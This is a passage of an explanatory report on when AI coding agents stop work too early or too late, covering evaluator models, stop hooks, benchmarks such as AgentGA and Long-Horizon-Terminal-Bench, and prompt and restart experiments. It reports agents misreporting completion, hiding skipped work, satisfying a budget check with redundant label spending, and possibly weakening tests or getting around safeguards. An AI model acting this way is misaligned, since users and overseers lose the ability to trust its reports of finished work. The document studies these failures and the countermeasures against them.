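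Such a message gives the agent more guidance than "continue", but the agent itself marks items as done, and Greenblatt's agents did not always do that truthfully. So Anthropic also suggests that the developer set completion criteria in advance and have a smaller model check the work against them after each turn. If the work falls short, the scaffold sends the reason back to the agent as its next message.

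The last remedy is to halt the run for a person to review if the scaffold has continued the same task two or three times and the agent is still stuck in the same place. Otherwise a blocked agent could use up the whole budget. Long streaks of failed experiments, like those in Karpathy's loop, can be normal in open-ended work, so the limit there should count turns in which the agent ran no experiment, not experiments that brought no gain.

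The system prompt should match these checks. According to ITHome, Anthropic advises developers to name the four unwanted stops and rule them out, and also to say when the agent should stop. Its examples are when work cannot proceed without the user and when someone has deliberately protected a resource. Without the second instruction, an agent that has learned to treat no obstacle as a valid reason to stop might try to get around a safeguard.

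### Who decides that a goal is met

Claude Code's /goal command builds such a checking model, or evaluator, into the scaffold. VentureBeat reports that the evaluator is Haiku, Anthropic's small model, by default, and gives "all tests in test/auth pass, and the lint step is clean" as a sample condition.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic advises writing a condition that the evaluator can judge from the conversation alone by specifying one measurable end state, a way to prove it, and any constraints on how the agent gets there. The end state could be an empty queue or a successful build, and the proof could be a test command that exits without an error. A constraint could be that no other test file changes, which stops the agent from reaching the goal by weakening other tests.

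The wording of the goal matters a good deal. VentureBeat describes a migration in which every automatic check looked green, although several pieces of the code had never been compiled, and nobody noticed for days. If the user had asked only for green checks, this run would have met the goal and ended. To prevent that, the user would have had to ask for a build of every piece, with its output shown in the conversation.

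A condition can also include a limit. Kno2gether, a third-party guide to the command, suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" for goals that the agent may never reach. Typing the command without a condition shows how many turns the evaluator has judged, how many tokens the run has used and the evaluator's latest reason for not ending it. A user who checks occasionally can see whether the agent keeps failing for the same reason.

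Even without such a clause, Anthropic says Claude Code eventually stops the run if the agent stalls, leaving the goal set. A user who comes back to a stopped run should therefore check whether the agent met the goal.

Claude Code's stop hooks can provide stronger evidence. Greenblatt's hook only looked for a set sentence, but a hook can also run a script, such as the test suite, and block the end of the turn until the script passes. Claude Code overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row, so an agent can still end its turn without passing the check.

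According to VentureBeat, OpenAI instead lets the working model decide when it is done, though users can attach their own evaluators. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that two of the biggest AI labs had shipped the same command days apart but disagreed about "who gets to declare 'done.'" He prefers a separate judge because he thinks the model that did the work is the worst judge of whether it is finished. VentureBeat cites no OpenAI document for the contrast and did not test the two commands against each other.

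Brownell thinks these loops suit work whose completion can be checked, such as a migration or fixing a broken test suite, and that people should judge work that needs design sense. Making a program faster falls between the two. The running time is easy to measure, but no test result shows that the agent has tried hard enough.

A user could write the condition about how the agent searches. For example, it could require the agent to profile the program, try at least five different approaches, record a measured time for each, and stop only when the last three have gained less than 1 per cent. The evaluator could check most of this from the conversation. But an agent could technically satisfy the condition with five small tweaks, which Greenblatt's research agents and Lin's equal-status agents preferred. Haiku would then have to judge whether the five approaches were really different, which is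 much harder than reading a test result.

### Keeping to the request

The developers write less about metric neglect than about stopping, and their closest advice concerns unrequested work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, when asked to add an open-ended feature, sometimes fixes nearby code, extends behaviour the task did not mention, or commits more test files than the change needs. The company says that telling the model to leave out such extras reduces them substantially, with no measurable change in task success.

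That should help with metric neglect, since effort spent on extras does not go to the metric. But it does not show how the model behaves when it has to rank several legitimate aims over a day of work. The sample instruction tells the model to report performance concerns without fixing them, which is sensible for a small feature but could cause trouble in a project meant to speed up code. A developer who uses it in such a project should make clear that performance is the request.

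Anthropic also addresses the loss of instructions during compaction. For scaffolds that write their own summaries with Fable 5.1, the company supplies an instruction to state exactly what the user asked for, decided or ruled out. The model is to stay close to the user's wording and condense its own explanations much further, so a rule such as "running time comes first" should survive. The summary should also record which approaches the agent set aside and why, which would help it avoid retrying them.

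### How often it happens

Companies usually publish a remedy only after customers complain or their own tests turn up the problem, so the guides are good evidence that early stops are common enough to document. They do not include figures for how often unattended runs end this way. Anthropic writes only that Fable 5.1 "sometimes" stops early. The company appears to have run some kind of comparison, since it claims that one passage keeps most of the effect, but it gives no numbers.

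The advice on finishing tasks does not cite a rate of early stops. System cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that developers publish with new models, would be a natural place for one. Anthropic has measured how long Claude Code works on each turn, from when the model starts to when it stops, but the measure does not distinguish between finishing a task, asking the user a question and being interrupted. Longer turns could mean fewer early stops, harder tasks or more checking.

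It is also risky to assume that a model doesn't have a problem because a guide doesn't mention it. In its overview of current models, Anthropic lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the topics for Claude Haiku 5.5 and "finishing long tasks" for Fable 5.1. It lists no similar topic for Opus 5.5, although the guide that ITHome describes discusses the problem at length. The overview covers differences from the previous model, so it can easily omit a fault that both models share.

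### Greenblatt's forecast, seven months on

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70 per cent that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45 per cent that it would be virtually eliminated. That behaviour included stopping early, skipping work and writing closing reports that hid the skipped work.

Some of Anthropic's descriptions of later models lend support to his view. Anthropic says that Opus 5 completes full tasks without leaving stubs or placeholders, which was one of the failures in the refactoring. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* credits that model with multiday runs and strong retention of its instructions. Anthropic sells these models, and it qualifies its claims elsewhere in its advice. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the Fable 5 guide, the model can occasionally end a turn deep in a long session by stating what it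 intends to do. A sample prompt in the summary also tells the model to report only work it has evidence for and to admit any step it skipped, so Anthropic apparently still saw a need to guard against inflated reports.

Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all came with advice on early stopping, so Anthropic had not virtually eliminated it by September. The failures seem milder than the ones Greenblatt described, because an agent that reports two unfinished endpoints is easier to correct than one that implies it has finished.

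Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists three changes in behaviour from Fable 5.1, and early stopping is not among them. That does not rule it out, because the guide refers developers to a separate page for other differences and would not list a habit that was unchanged from Fable 5.1. One listed change is that Fable 5.2 can start subagents to review its own work at high effort settings, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks. This could make it stop too late, and Anthropic warns that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

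Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes two of Anthropic's demonstrations with Fable 5.2. In the first, an engineer asked the model to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and an installer. In the second, a similar team of agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. That took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude.

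Runs like these show that the model and its scaffold together can keep going for days. They are weaker evidence of how readily the model itself stops, because a coordinating agent can hand unfinished work to another subagent, as Greenblatt's planner did. Anthropic also chose which projects to publicise, and Mediasat does not report how often the engineer stepped in. In a launch testimonial quoted in TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, a Shopify engineer says he trusts Fable 5.2 to complete work "with little intervention" once he has refined the idea over a few turns.

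The forecast runs until April 2027. On this evidence, a great reduction looks plausible, but virtual elimination looks less likely than it did in April because Anthropic was still writing new countermeasures in September. Settling the question would require running Opus 4.5 and a current model on the same long tasks in the same scaffold, then counting each model's early stops and undisclosed omissions.

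## Where recorded runs stop: early on open-ended work, late on bug fixes

Greenblatt, Lin and Anthropic all describe agents stopping early, but none of them reports how often it happens. Several research groups have recorded large sets of runs and measured when agents stop. In the clearest open-ended case, most agents quit with nearly nine tenths of their allowance unused. On bug fixes, agents that succeed usually keep working well after the code is correct.

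### Told to run 180 experiments

*AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) had agents write prediction programs for 16 past competitions on Kaggle, a website that ranks entries to machine-learning contests. In each experiment, the agent's program learns from part of the data and is scored on the rest. The task is open-ended, and the agent sees its metric after every attempt.

Tan and colleagues' system, AgentGA, splits the work into many short sessions. It runs three agents per round, each with a fresh context, and assigns each one three new experiments, for a total of up to 180 experiments over at most 20 rounds. Most later agents receive a copy of an earlier agent's files, including its code, notes and recorded results. For comparison, they also assigned all 180 experiments to a single agent in one session, using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the same scaffold. Its prompt differed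 from a first-round agent's in only one line, where the number of attempts requested was 180 instead of 3.

Of the 16 single agents, 14 chose to stop before using 90 per cent of the allowance. The median was 22.5 experiments, or 12.5 per cent of the allowance. All 14 mentioned the allowance while planning, and 13 noted in a final audit that they had left part of it unused, so they had not lost track of it. Eleven of those 13 explained that the score had levelled off or that the remaining differences were too small to trust. One agent ran 29 experiments and called this "a justified early stop". The context window had not forced the agents to stop, since the typical conversation had filled only about 60 per cent of it.

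These runs clearly meet two of the three conditions for an early stop. The instruction asked for 180 experiments, and most of the allowance remained. The third condition is that worthwhile gains were left, and the timing of the best scores suggests they were. Of the 14 agents, 11 recorded their best score in the final fifth of their experiments. If late attempts had been no better than early ones, only about three would have been expected to. Most agents therefore quit soon after an improvement, which fits poorly with the claim that the score had converged.

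Second, AgentGA later beat the score the single agent had stopped at in 11 of the 14 competitions. One of the larger gaps on Kaggle's own leaderboard was in the competition where the agent had called its stop justified. The agent's program ranked above 73 per cent of the human teams there, while AgentGA's climbed from 557th place to 18th over 17 generations of agents, which put it above 99 per cent.

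This is stronger evidence than a user's impression that an agent gave up, because the same model with the same tools did find better programs. But AgentGA started over instead of continuing the stopped runs, and it kept three lines of work going in parallel, so a single agent prompted to continue might not have done as well. Tan and colleagues also ran a version in which no agent inherited files from earlier ones. On average, its programs ranked above 67 per cent of the human teams, compared with 61 per cent for the single agent and 71 per cent for AgentGA. Part of the gain may therefore come from making many independent attempts, which prompting one agent to continue would not provide.

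AgentGA ran 4.7 times as many experiments as the single agent, and its model calls cost 20.7 times as much, at $9.69 per competition compared with roughly 47 cents. Many users would pay that for a clearly better program, but these figures leave out the cost of training and scoring the programs, which took most of the running time.

A higher score is not always a real improvement, either. In one competition, the test data came from a later period than the data the agents worked with. Tan and colleagues traced one line of work there in which the agents' own score improved by 10 per cent while the program fell on Kaggle's leaderboard. The single agent, which had done less, ranked far higher. Across all 16 competitions, AgentGA's average lead over the single agent on the leaderboard was 9.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that just includes zero. There is therefore stronger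 evidence that agents could have raised their scores further than that they could have improved what the scores are meant to measure.

Automatic stopping rules also end open-ended runs too soon. AgentGA ends a search after three rounds without a new best result. In the version without inherited files, this rule would have ended the typical search after 6 of its 20 rounds. The other 14 rounds raised the average ranking by only about 1.5 percentage points.

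### Runs that the clock ended

Most failures on a wider range of long tasks had another cause. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as speeding up a database, reproducing a published experiment or repairing a climate-data audit. Each run had 90 minutes. Hidden checks scored runs from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a run counted as resolved at 0.95 or above.

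Li and colleagues sorted 660 unresolved runs by how they ended. In 518 of them, or 79 per cent, time ran out while the agent was still working. In 124, or 19 per cent, the agent ended the run itself, and the rest ended in scaffold errors. The runs that timed out were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. A nudge to keep working could not have helped in those runs, because the agent had not stopped.

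However, a short limit also hides early stops. An agent that would have quit after two hours with half the job undone counts as a timeout if the scaffold cuts it off at 90 minutes. The benchmark's designers had also adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for one model within 90 minutes, which made frequent timeouts likely. The 79 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when they have a day.

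Among the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, 14 had scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these "false finishes", because the agent had done most of the work and wrongly judged it complete. Seven of the 14 came from seven models that stopped at nearly the same point on one task, a set of legal matters, with about 20 minutes left. Those seven may have missed the same easily overlooked part of the task. Other runs ended much earlier. Kimi K2.6 had an average score of 0.11 when it quit, compared with 0.51 for the later Kimi K2.7 Code.

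*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the benchmark, shows more clearly when agents try to stop. It tested 15 models on 77 tasks, with three hours per run and a hidden score check every 30 minutes. When an agent claimed to be finished, the scaffold checked the work and resumed the run if the work fell short. The benchmark therefore recorded both when the agent first tried to stop and what it achieved afterwards.

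GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved the most tasks, first claimed completion after medians of 7 and 8 minutes, respectively. Some of those claims may have been correct, but Astra needed a median of 24 minutes for the tasks it solved. A scaffold that accepted the model's first claim would have ended half of Astra's runs within 7 minutes. Four other models, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often ran for 1.5 to 2.5 hours before their first claim, so the best models on this benchmark most needed a completion check.

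Across all models, 92 per cent of completion claims came from runs that never passed. This figure makes the agents look worse than they are, because one failing run can produce many claims. Astra made an average of 24 claims per unsolved run, and MiniMax M3 made 58. A rejected claim had little consequence for the agents, so they may have begun to use claims to test their work. The timing of the first claim is better evidence, because the agent had not yet had a claim rejected.

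Continuing often improved the results. Agents reached 42 per cent of their solutions after the first hour and 21 per cent after the second. The average score rose from 0.29 at the first check to 0.43 at the end. Only 65 runs ended with a score more than 0.05 below that of an earlier check, mostly on games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo progress.

But late solutions were expensive. Because the prompt grows with every step, the third hour accounted for 51 per cent of the spending but only 21 per cent of the solutions. Li and colleagues estimate that a solution cost $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third, although discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap. An agent that stops after an hour has stopped too early only if the user would pay $708 for another solution.

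### After the first correct fix

Most research on when agents stop fixing bugs uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public software projects. Each report comes with tests the agent does not see, and a fix counts as correct if it passes them.

*Termination Lag* ran these tests on every version of the code only after the run ended, so the measurement could not affect the agent's decisions. If a run has S steps and the fix first passes at step F, the lag is S − F and its share of the run is (S − F)/S.

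The table gives medians for runs that ended with a correct fix, except that GPT-6 Luna's first figure covers every run that found one.

| Model and tasks | Step of first correct fix | Steps after it | Share of the run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 50 | 56 | 54% |
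| Claude Haiku 5.5, Python | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The agent's first change to the source code was correct in 38 to 82 per cent of the runs that ever found a correct fix, depending on the model and tasks. In about half or more of the later steps, the agent ran tests, wrote new ones or built the program. In another 15 to 29 per cent, it read files or searched the code. Most models rarely changed the source again.

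This extra work is mostly harmless. Between 61 and 96 per cent of the runs that found a correct fix kept it intact until the end. In others, the agent broke the fix and then repaired it, as in 31 per cent of Laguna-XS.2's runs on the nine-language tasks. In 1 to 8 per cent, the agent broke the fix and submitted a wrong version. Those runs would have succeeded if the agent had stopped while the fix was correct, but it had no way to detect that.

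*Done, But Still Working* examines what a coding agent does after it first sees the project's tests pass in its own run. It draws on about 6,000 runs of eight openly available models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after that first pass, which accounted for 42 per cent of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87 per cent of those runs, the agent then submitted the code it already had. In SWE-agent, 66 per cent of the cost came after the first pass.

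### What simple stopping rules save and lose

Researchers can also use the recordings in *Done, But Still Working* to test a stopping rule without rerunning the agents. The rule doesn't affect what an agent sees or does until it ends the run, so they can cut each recorded run where the rule would have ended it and compare the shortened run's cost and correctness with the full run's.

The simplest stopping rule is to submit the code as soon as one of the agent's own tests passes. In the main experiments, with Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, this rule cut the cost by about a quarter but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. Passing the agent's own tests is weak evidence that the code is correct, since the hidden tests failed in about 30 per cent of the runs in which the rule would have stopped.

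A more cautious rule stops a run only after the tests have passed twice on the same version of the code. On 386 new runs, it saved 23 per cent of the cost and lost 1 percentage point. *Done, But Still Working* had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss before those runs, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a loss above that limit.

The loss depends on what the agent would have done next. *Done, But Still Working* writes the change in the share of solved tasks as −r × u × δ:

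- r is the share of runs that the rule cuts short.
- u is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its code.
- δ is the average benefit of those changes, counting a repaired fix as +1 and a broken one as −1.

The formula explains why the cautious rule lost only 0.3 points over all the runs with Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, but 2.8 points with the same model in SWE-agent. Later changes were about equally useful in both (δ of 0.07 and 0.08), but in SWE-agent the agent went on to change its code in 40 per cent of the runs the rule would have cut short, compared with 10 per cent in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, δ was negative because later changes broke more fixes than they repaired, so stopping sooner slightly increased the number of solved tasks.

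Getting the agent to stop by itself was harder. The standard mini-SWE-agent prompt ends its recommended workflow by telling the agent to test edge cases. Replacing that step with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4 per cent. Training worked better. *Done, But Still Working* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off at the second passing test. The fine-tuned model stopped sooner on unfamiliar tasks, saving 30 per cent and losing about 1.2 points. When the training runs were instead cut off at random moments, the agent learned to quit early and solved only 2.2 per cent of the tasks.

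A stopping rule with perfect hindsight could save far more, between 73 and 90 per cent of the cost. About half of that saving would come from ending successful runs as soon as the code was correct, and the rest from abandoning runs that never succeed. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded bug-fixing runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same bug. After 20,000 tokens, its predictors were no better than chance at picking which of two attempts at one bug would succeed. The predictors could distinguish hard bugs from easy ones somewhat, but that does not show whether a particular run has gone wrong.

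Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated abandoning weak-looking runs and starting again within the same total budget. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold, letting the first run continue solved more bugs at a lower average cost. This suggests that a scaffold should not abandon a run just because its start looks weak. The replacement runs inherited nothing, so the result is not evidence against restarting with a fresh context while keeping the files.

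### Extra rounds and the first passing test

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) tested two Anthropic models, a Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, on 55 bugs. They let the agent work on each bug for up to four rounds, stopping once it was fixed, and scored each round by the share of tests that passed. At most 2.9 per cent of rounds lowered the score. That figure appears to include rounds that never ran, because the scaffold stopped at the first success and recorded perfect scores for the remaining rounds. The risk in a round that did run was therefore probably higher, though still small.

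On bugs it had not yet fixed, Sonnet improved the score in about 42 per cent of second rounds, 36 per cent of third rounds and 22 per cent of fourth rounds. Haiku did so in 16, 7 and 9 per cent. Later rounds contain fewer and harder bugs, so some of the decline reflects which bugs were left. Another attempt at an unfixed bug was often worth making for Sonnet, whereas extra steps on an already correct fix in *Termination Lag* could gain nothing, and the agent doesn't know which of these situations it is in.

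Some models appear to rely on their own tests more than other models do. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to write tests for a missing function, write the function, and then revise both for up to ten rounds. The agent could end the run after any round, even if its tests had just passed and the scaffold had suggested making them stricter.

DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely stopped after the first round, even when its tests had passed. It gained the most from revision and ended with 91 per cent of the functions correct. GPT-5-mini stopped sooner, usually after its tests had passed, and reached 78 per cent. Qwen3-Coder sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing, and reached 59 per cent. All three improved little after the sixth or seventh round.

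Yu and colleagues link DeepSeek's larger gain to its tendency to keep going, but DeepSeek also wrote better tests, so each extra round gave it more reliable feedback. GPT-5-mini might have gained less from the same number of rounds. Stopping with a failing test is not always a mistake, because the test may be wrong. The comparison does not separate those cases from the ones in which Qwen3-Coder stopped too early.

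### Whether the results conflict

Part of the contrast between the two kinds of task comes from the scoring. Once a bug fix passes the hidden tests, no further work can raise its score, so every later step counts towards a late stop, including a sensible last check. On the Kaggle tasks a higher score is always conceivable, so an agent can stop too early but can hardly be shown to have stopped too late. The same cautious agent would therefore tend to appear to stop too late on bug fixes and too early on Kaggle tasks.

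The late-stop figures in *Termination Lag* also cover only runs that ended with a correct fix. A failed run may have stopped too early, but it has no correct version from which to measure a lag. Qwen3-Coder solved 44 per cent of the Python bugs, and half of all its runs had ended by step 53 of a possible 100, so some of its failed runs must have ended with steps left. Sonnet's later rounds suggest that such runs can contain worthwhile gains, so some bug-fixing runs probably also stop too early, and this method does not count them.

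The difference between models can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Flash stopped early in one experiment and late in the other. It powered the agents that stopped after an eighth of their Kaggle experiments. In bug fixing, 41 per cent of its runs included a passing test of its own, and about 40 per cent of the cost of those runs came after the first pass. The two experiments used different scaffolds and possibly different releases of the model, so they don't isolate the effect of the task. But they make it hard to describe this model as simply inclined to quit or to persist.

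The prompts also differed. The bug-fix prompt included an instruction to test edge cases, which encourages extra checking, but removing it made only a modest difference. The Kaggle prompt asked for 180 attempts, and most agents knowingly ran far fewer. In both cases, the agents only partly followed an instruction about how long to work, working too long on bug fixes and too little on Kaggle.

Agents may put in a habitual amount of effort that depends only weakly on what the task needs. The records from AgentGA are consistent with this. Agents asked for 3 new experiments typically made 126 model calls, and those asked for 180 made 209, about 1.7 times as many calls for a request sixty times larger. The comparison is rough, because most agents in the short sessions also spent some calls reading files they had inherited. An agent with such a habit would keep working after its first edit had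 fixed a bug, and stop too early on a search that needs hundreds of experiments. It would also reliably complete small requests, and 98 per cent of the agents that Tan and colleagues asked for 3 experiments ran at least 3.

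## Experiments that change the prompt or restart the agent

Recorded runs show when an agent stopped, but not what would have kept it working usefully. To find that out, researchers have to run the same task many times, varying one thing between runs, such as the prompt, the scaffold's reply when the agent tries to finish, or how much of the earlier conversation the agent can see. Fulcrum Research, a group that studies long-running agents, published detailed experiments of this kind in June 2026. Its agents were improving a prompt for writing poems, so researchers need separate evidence to tell which results hold for code.

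### A hidden judge and a budget of labels

The task comes from Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization*. An agent writes instructions for another model, which writes poems on a set of topics. A judge model scores each poem against a rubric that the agent cannot see. The rubrics reward stylistic features modelled on various poets, and a poem with only some of them earns partial credit. The agent has to work out from the scores which features the rubric rewards.

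Each scored poem uses one label, and the agent has a fixed number of labels. It chooses the size of each batch, so it can try many ideas on a few poems each or test fewer ideas more reliably. At the end it submits a final prompt, which Fulcrum tests on new topics. The score is based on how much of the gap the agent closed between a prompt with no guidance and one that includes the rubric, so 0.4 means it closed about 40 per cent.

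Fulcrum chose a small artificial task because long agent runs are expensive and vary so much that the effect of a single change is hard to detect. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. The budget was 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels. Fulcrum ran each version several times with each of five judges.

### Gain per label and share of the budget

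Fulcrum splits an agent's performance into efficiency, which is the gain in score per label, and propensity, which is how much of the budget the agent uses before it stops. Roughly,

final score ≈ starting score + e × p × B,

where B is the budget in labels, p is the share of it that the agent uses, and e is the average gain per label.

Suppose an agent starts with a score of 0 and may use up to 1,000 labels. Its score rises by 0.1 for every 100 labels, and it stops after 300, so it ends at 0.3. If a better prompt raises the gain to 0.15 per 100 labels, the agent reaches 0.45 with the same 300 labels. If a change to the scaffold keeps it going for 600 labels at the old rate, it reaches 0.6. But if it uses the extra 300 labels to score the same prompt again, its label use doubles but its score stays at 0.3.

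With small budgets, Fulcrum's agents used nearly all their labels by default. As the budget grew, they used more labels but a much smaller share of the budget. This fits the AgentGA runs, where effort grew far less than the number of experiments requested.

A newer model did not solve the problem. In Fulcrum's tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 beat every other model when labels were scarce, but its score levelled off at the largest budget, at about the same level as Opus 4.6.

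### Telling the agent how high the score can go

Fulcrum tried two general prompts with a budget of 1,000 labels. One told the agent that it could learn the task from the feedback, that some prompt would score about 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score of around 4 was far from the best. The other gave advice on how to search, such as looking for qualitatively different ideas and comparing high-scoring poems with low-scoring ones.

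When Fulcrum gave GPT-5.5 only the information about achievable scores, the model's score rose from 0.133 to 0.412, a larger effect than on Opus 4.6.

In later experiments, Fulcrum used both prompts together. With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents given the prompts stopped after fewer labels than agents without them, but they used about 1.3 times as many tokens and ended with higher scores. They apparently thought more about each result. Anyone who looked only at the share of the label budget used would have concluded that the prompts made early stopping worse.

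Fulcrum could make this promise truthfully because it wrote the rubrics. The owner of a slow program often doesn't know how fast it could be, although a rival program, an older version or a known hardware limit may give some idea. If the promised level can't be reached, the same prompt could keep an agent searching for a solution that doesn't exist.

Fulcrum also wrote a long addition to the system prompt that told the agent to really try and explained what that means, without referring to the task, but it did not improve performance. Fulcrum mentions this only briefly among its failed attempts and says that more work on the wording might have helped.

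### Orders to continue

A scaffold can also keep the agent working after it submits. In Fulcrum's "work harder" loop, the scaffold saved each final submission as a checkpoint and prompted the agent to think of new hypotheses and keep improving. With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed they had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. They kept answering the messages but stopped using labels, with more than half the budget left on average. One agent reported that it had run over 60 experiments with 3,400 labels and that its prompt was optimal.

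Many of these claims were probably wrong, because the same model scored higher with the same budget in other versions of the scaffold. The nudge changed what the agents wrote but didn't give them a new way to search.

Fulcrum then locked the final test until agents had used 95 per cent of their labels, and the scaffold told them about this rule. Late in the run, the agents began requesting very large batches of poems from prompts they had already tested. They met the 95 per cent requirement, but their scores were poor for the number of labels they had used.

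A completion check that measures how much of the budget an agent has used is therefore about as easy to get past as Greenblatt's stop hook. An agent working on a codebase could satisfy it by rerunning the same benchmark until the budget ran out.

### Shorter conversations

The most effective scaffold changes reduced how much of the earlier conversation stayed in the agent's context. In one version, submitting a prompt ended the agent's session. The scaffold then started a new agent in the same workspace with the saved prompt, the previous agent's summary and all the earlier results. In another, the same agent continued, but the scaffold compacted the conversation every 40,000 tokens and kept only about the last 5,000 in full.

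The restart and compaction both led the agents to use more labels and produced the highest scores. The restart overrides the agent's decision to stop, as the "work harder" loop does. Compaction doesn't include an instruction to continue, but it also made the agents persist longer, so conversation length seems to affect how much effort an agent makes. Tan and colleagues got a similar increase in persistence from restarts. With them, a typical AgentGA search ran 240.5 experiments, more than ten times as many as a single session.

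Restarts helped even without the prompt about achievable scores, but combining the two worked better. Fulcrum's best methods roughly doubled the score at every budget.

Restarts also helped agents that were already using all their labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels, Fulcrum ran five agents in a row and told each one that it had only 200. Scores rose even though the total stayed the same. With a budget of 100, stages of 10 labels worked better than stages of 20, and both beat a single session.

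The agents with restarts or frequent compaction used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with the same prompt and one long session. They improved at about the same rate per token but kept going for longer. Their apparently higher efficiency per label therefore comes partly from a greater propensity to spend tokens. A user whose main cost is running the model would pay for most of the improvement in extra tokens. Restarts or frequent compaction would be a better bargain for someone whose benchmark takes an hour on an expensive machine, because the extra tokens cost little compared with running the benchmark.

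Restarts are also easier on this task than on a large codebase. The new agent inherits a short prompt and some files of scores, whereas a half-finished change to a program may depend on plans that nobody wrote down. *Handoff Debt* (2026) points out that two agents can leave the same code behind but give their successors very different amounts of work. One successor may continue at once, while another has to make many tool calls, reading scratch files and an incomplete command history to work out what its predecessor intended.

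### One sentence from a person

Restarts are not always necessary. In the AutoEvolver project, described in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?* (2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, three mathematical problems on which specialised AI systems had published records. The agent received a description of each problem, a naive starting solution and a script that scored its attempts. When it seemed to have stalled, a person sent it a one-sentence prompt.

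One problem was to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The agent reached 2.50, called this a good result and was ready to stop. Liu and colleagues told it that the record was 2.6359 and added, "I believe you can beat it." The agent switched to different methods and finished at 2.63598844, just above the published 2.63598308.

Another was the Erdős minimum overlap problem. It asks how to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that no single difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. Lower scores are better. The agent reached 0.38087447, beating the record of 0.38087532. It called this its final result and listed three checks that had found no further improvement. The person replied, "let's try more rounds", and asked for larger improvements.

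The agent ran more searches and at first took their failure as further evidence that its solution could not be beaten. Then it tried representing the solution on a finer grid, and the score improved. It continued in that direction for about 12 hours and ended with a score of 0.38086945, which made its lead over the old record about seven times larger.

Liu and colleagues call this method aspiration prompting. They conclude that agents tend to "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that seems good enough. But only the message about circle packing contained a target. The message about the Erdős problem contained no more information than Fulcrum's "work harder" reply, and it still worked. It may have helped that a person sent it once, since Greenblatt's agents also responded better to a person than to an automatic reviewer. The agent also had a good idea readily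 available that it had not tried.

The gains differ greatly in size. The improvement from 2.50 to 2.636 is about 5 per cent. On the Erdős problem, the agent's total gain after the nudge was about 0.0013 per cent of the score. On the third problem, a question about how far a function must overlap with itself, the agent worked for about 40 hours and beat the record by roughly one part in a billion. Gains this small may matter to a mathematician, but a 0.0013 per cent speedup in a program would be too small to notice.

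These runs are good evidence that the agent stopped with gains still available, because the same agent went on to find them. They are weaker evidence that the wording of the nudge mattered, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the runs with a different message or a bare "continue". The agent could also search the web, and on the circle problem it used a method from a GitHub discussion to raise its score to 2.619. The same page included a result of 2.635977, so an agent that had kept going might have learned the target by itself.

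The nudges also left other faults in place. On the third problem, the agent tried one optimisation method more than 15 times over 586 messages, repeatedly forgetting that it had not worked. On the Erdős problem, it left nearly 60 per cent of the notifications from its own background tasks unread. Such lapses would do more harm in a long refactoring, where the agent has to remember which parts of the program it has changed as well as which ideas it has tried.

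### Restarts on programs with a score

No published experiment appears to repeat Fulcrum's full comparison on an existing codebase. The closest test on programs is *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study. The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent on 13 open-ended tasks, using two OpenAI models. Most tasks require a program whose score can keep rising, such as one that packs shapes or schedules jobs on machines. In another, the agent has to speed up code for a simulated processor. Each run lasted from several hours to several days and used about $60 to $1,000 of computing.

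Whenever an agent stopped, the scaffold sent it a message that the task had "no fixed 'done'" and that it should not stop. Every run received this message, so the study does not test the message's effect. It also does not show that the agents were willing to work, because the budget was in model tokens, which an agent uses up just by replying. Fulcrum's agents, by contrast, could refuse to spend their labels.

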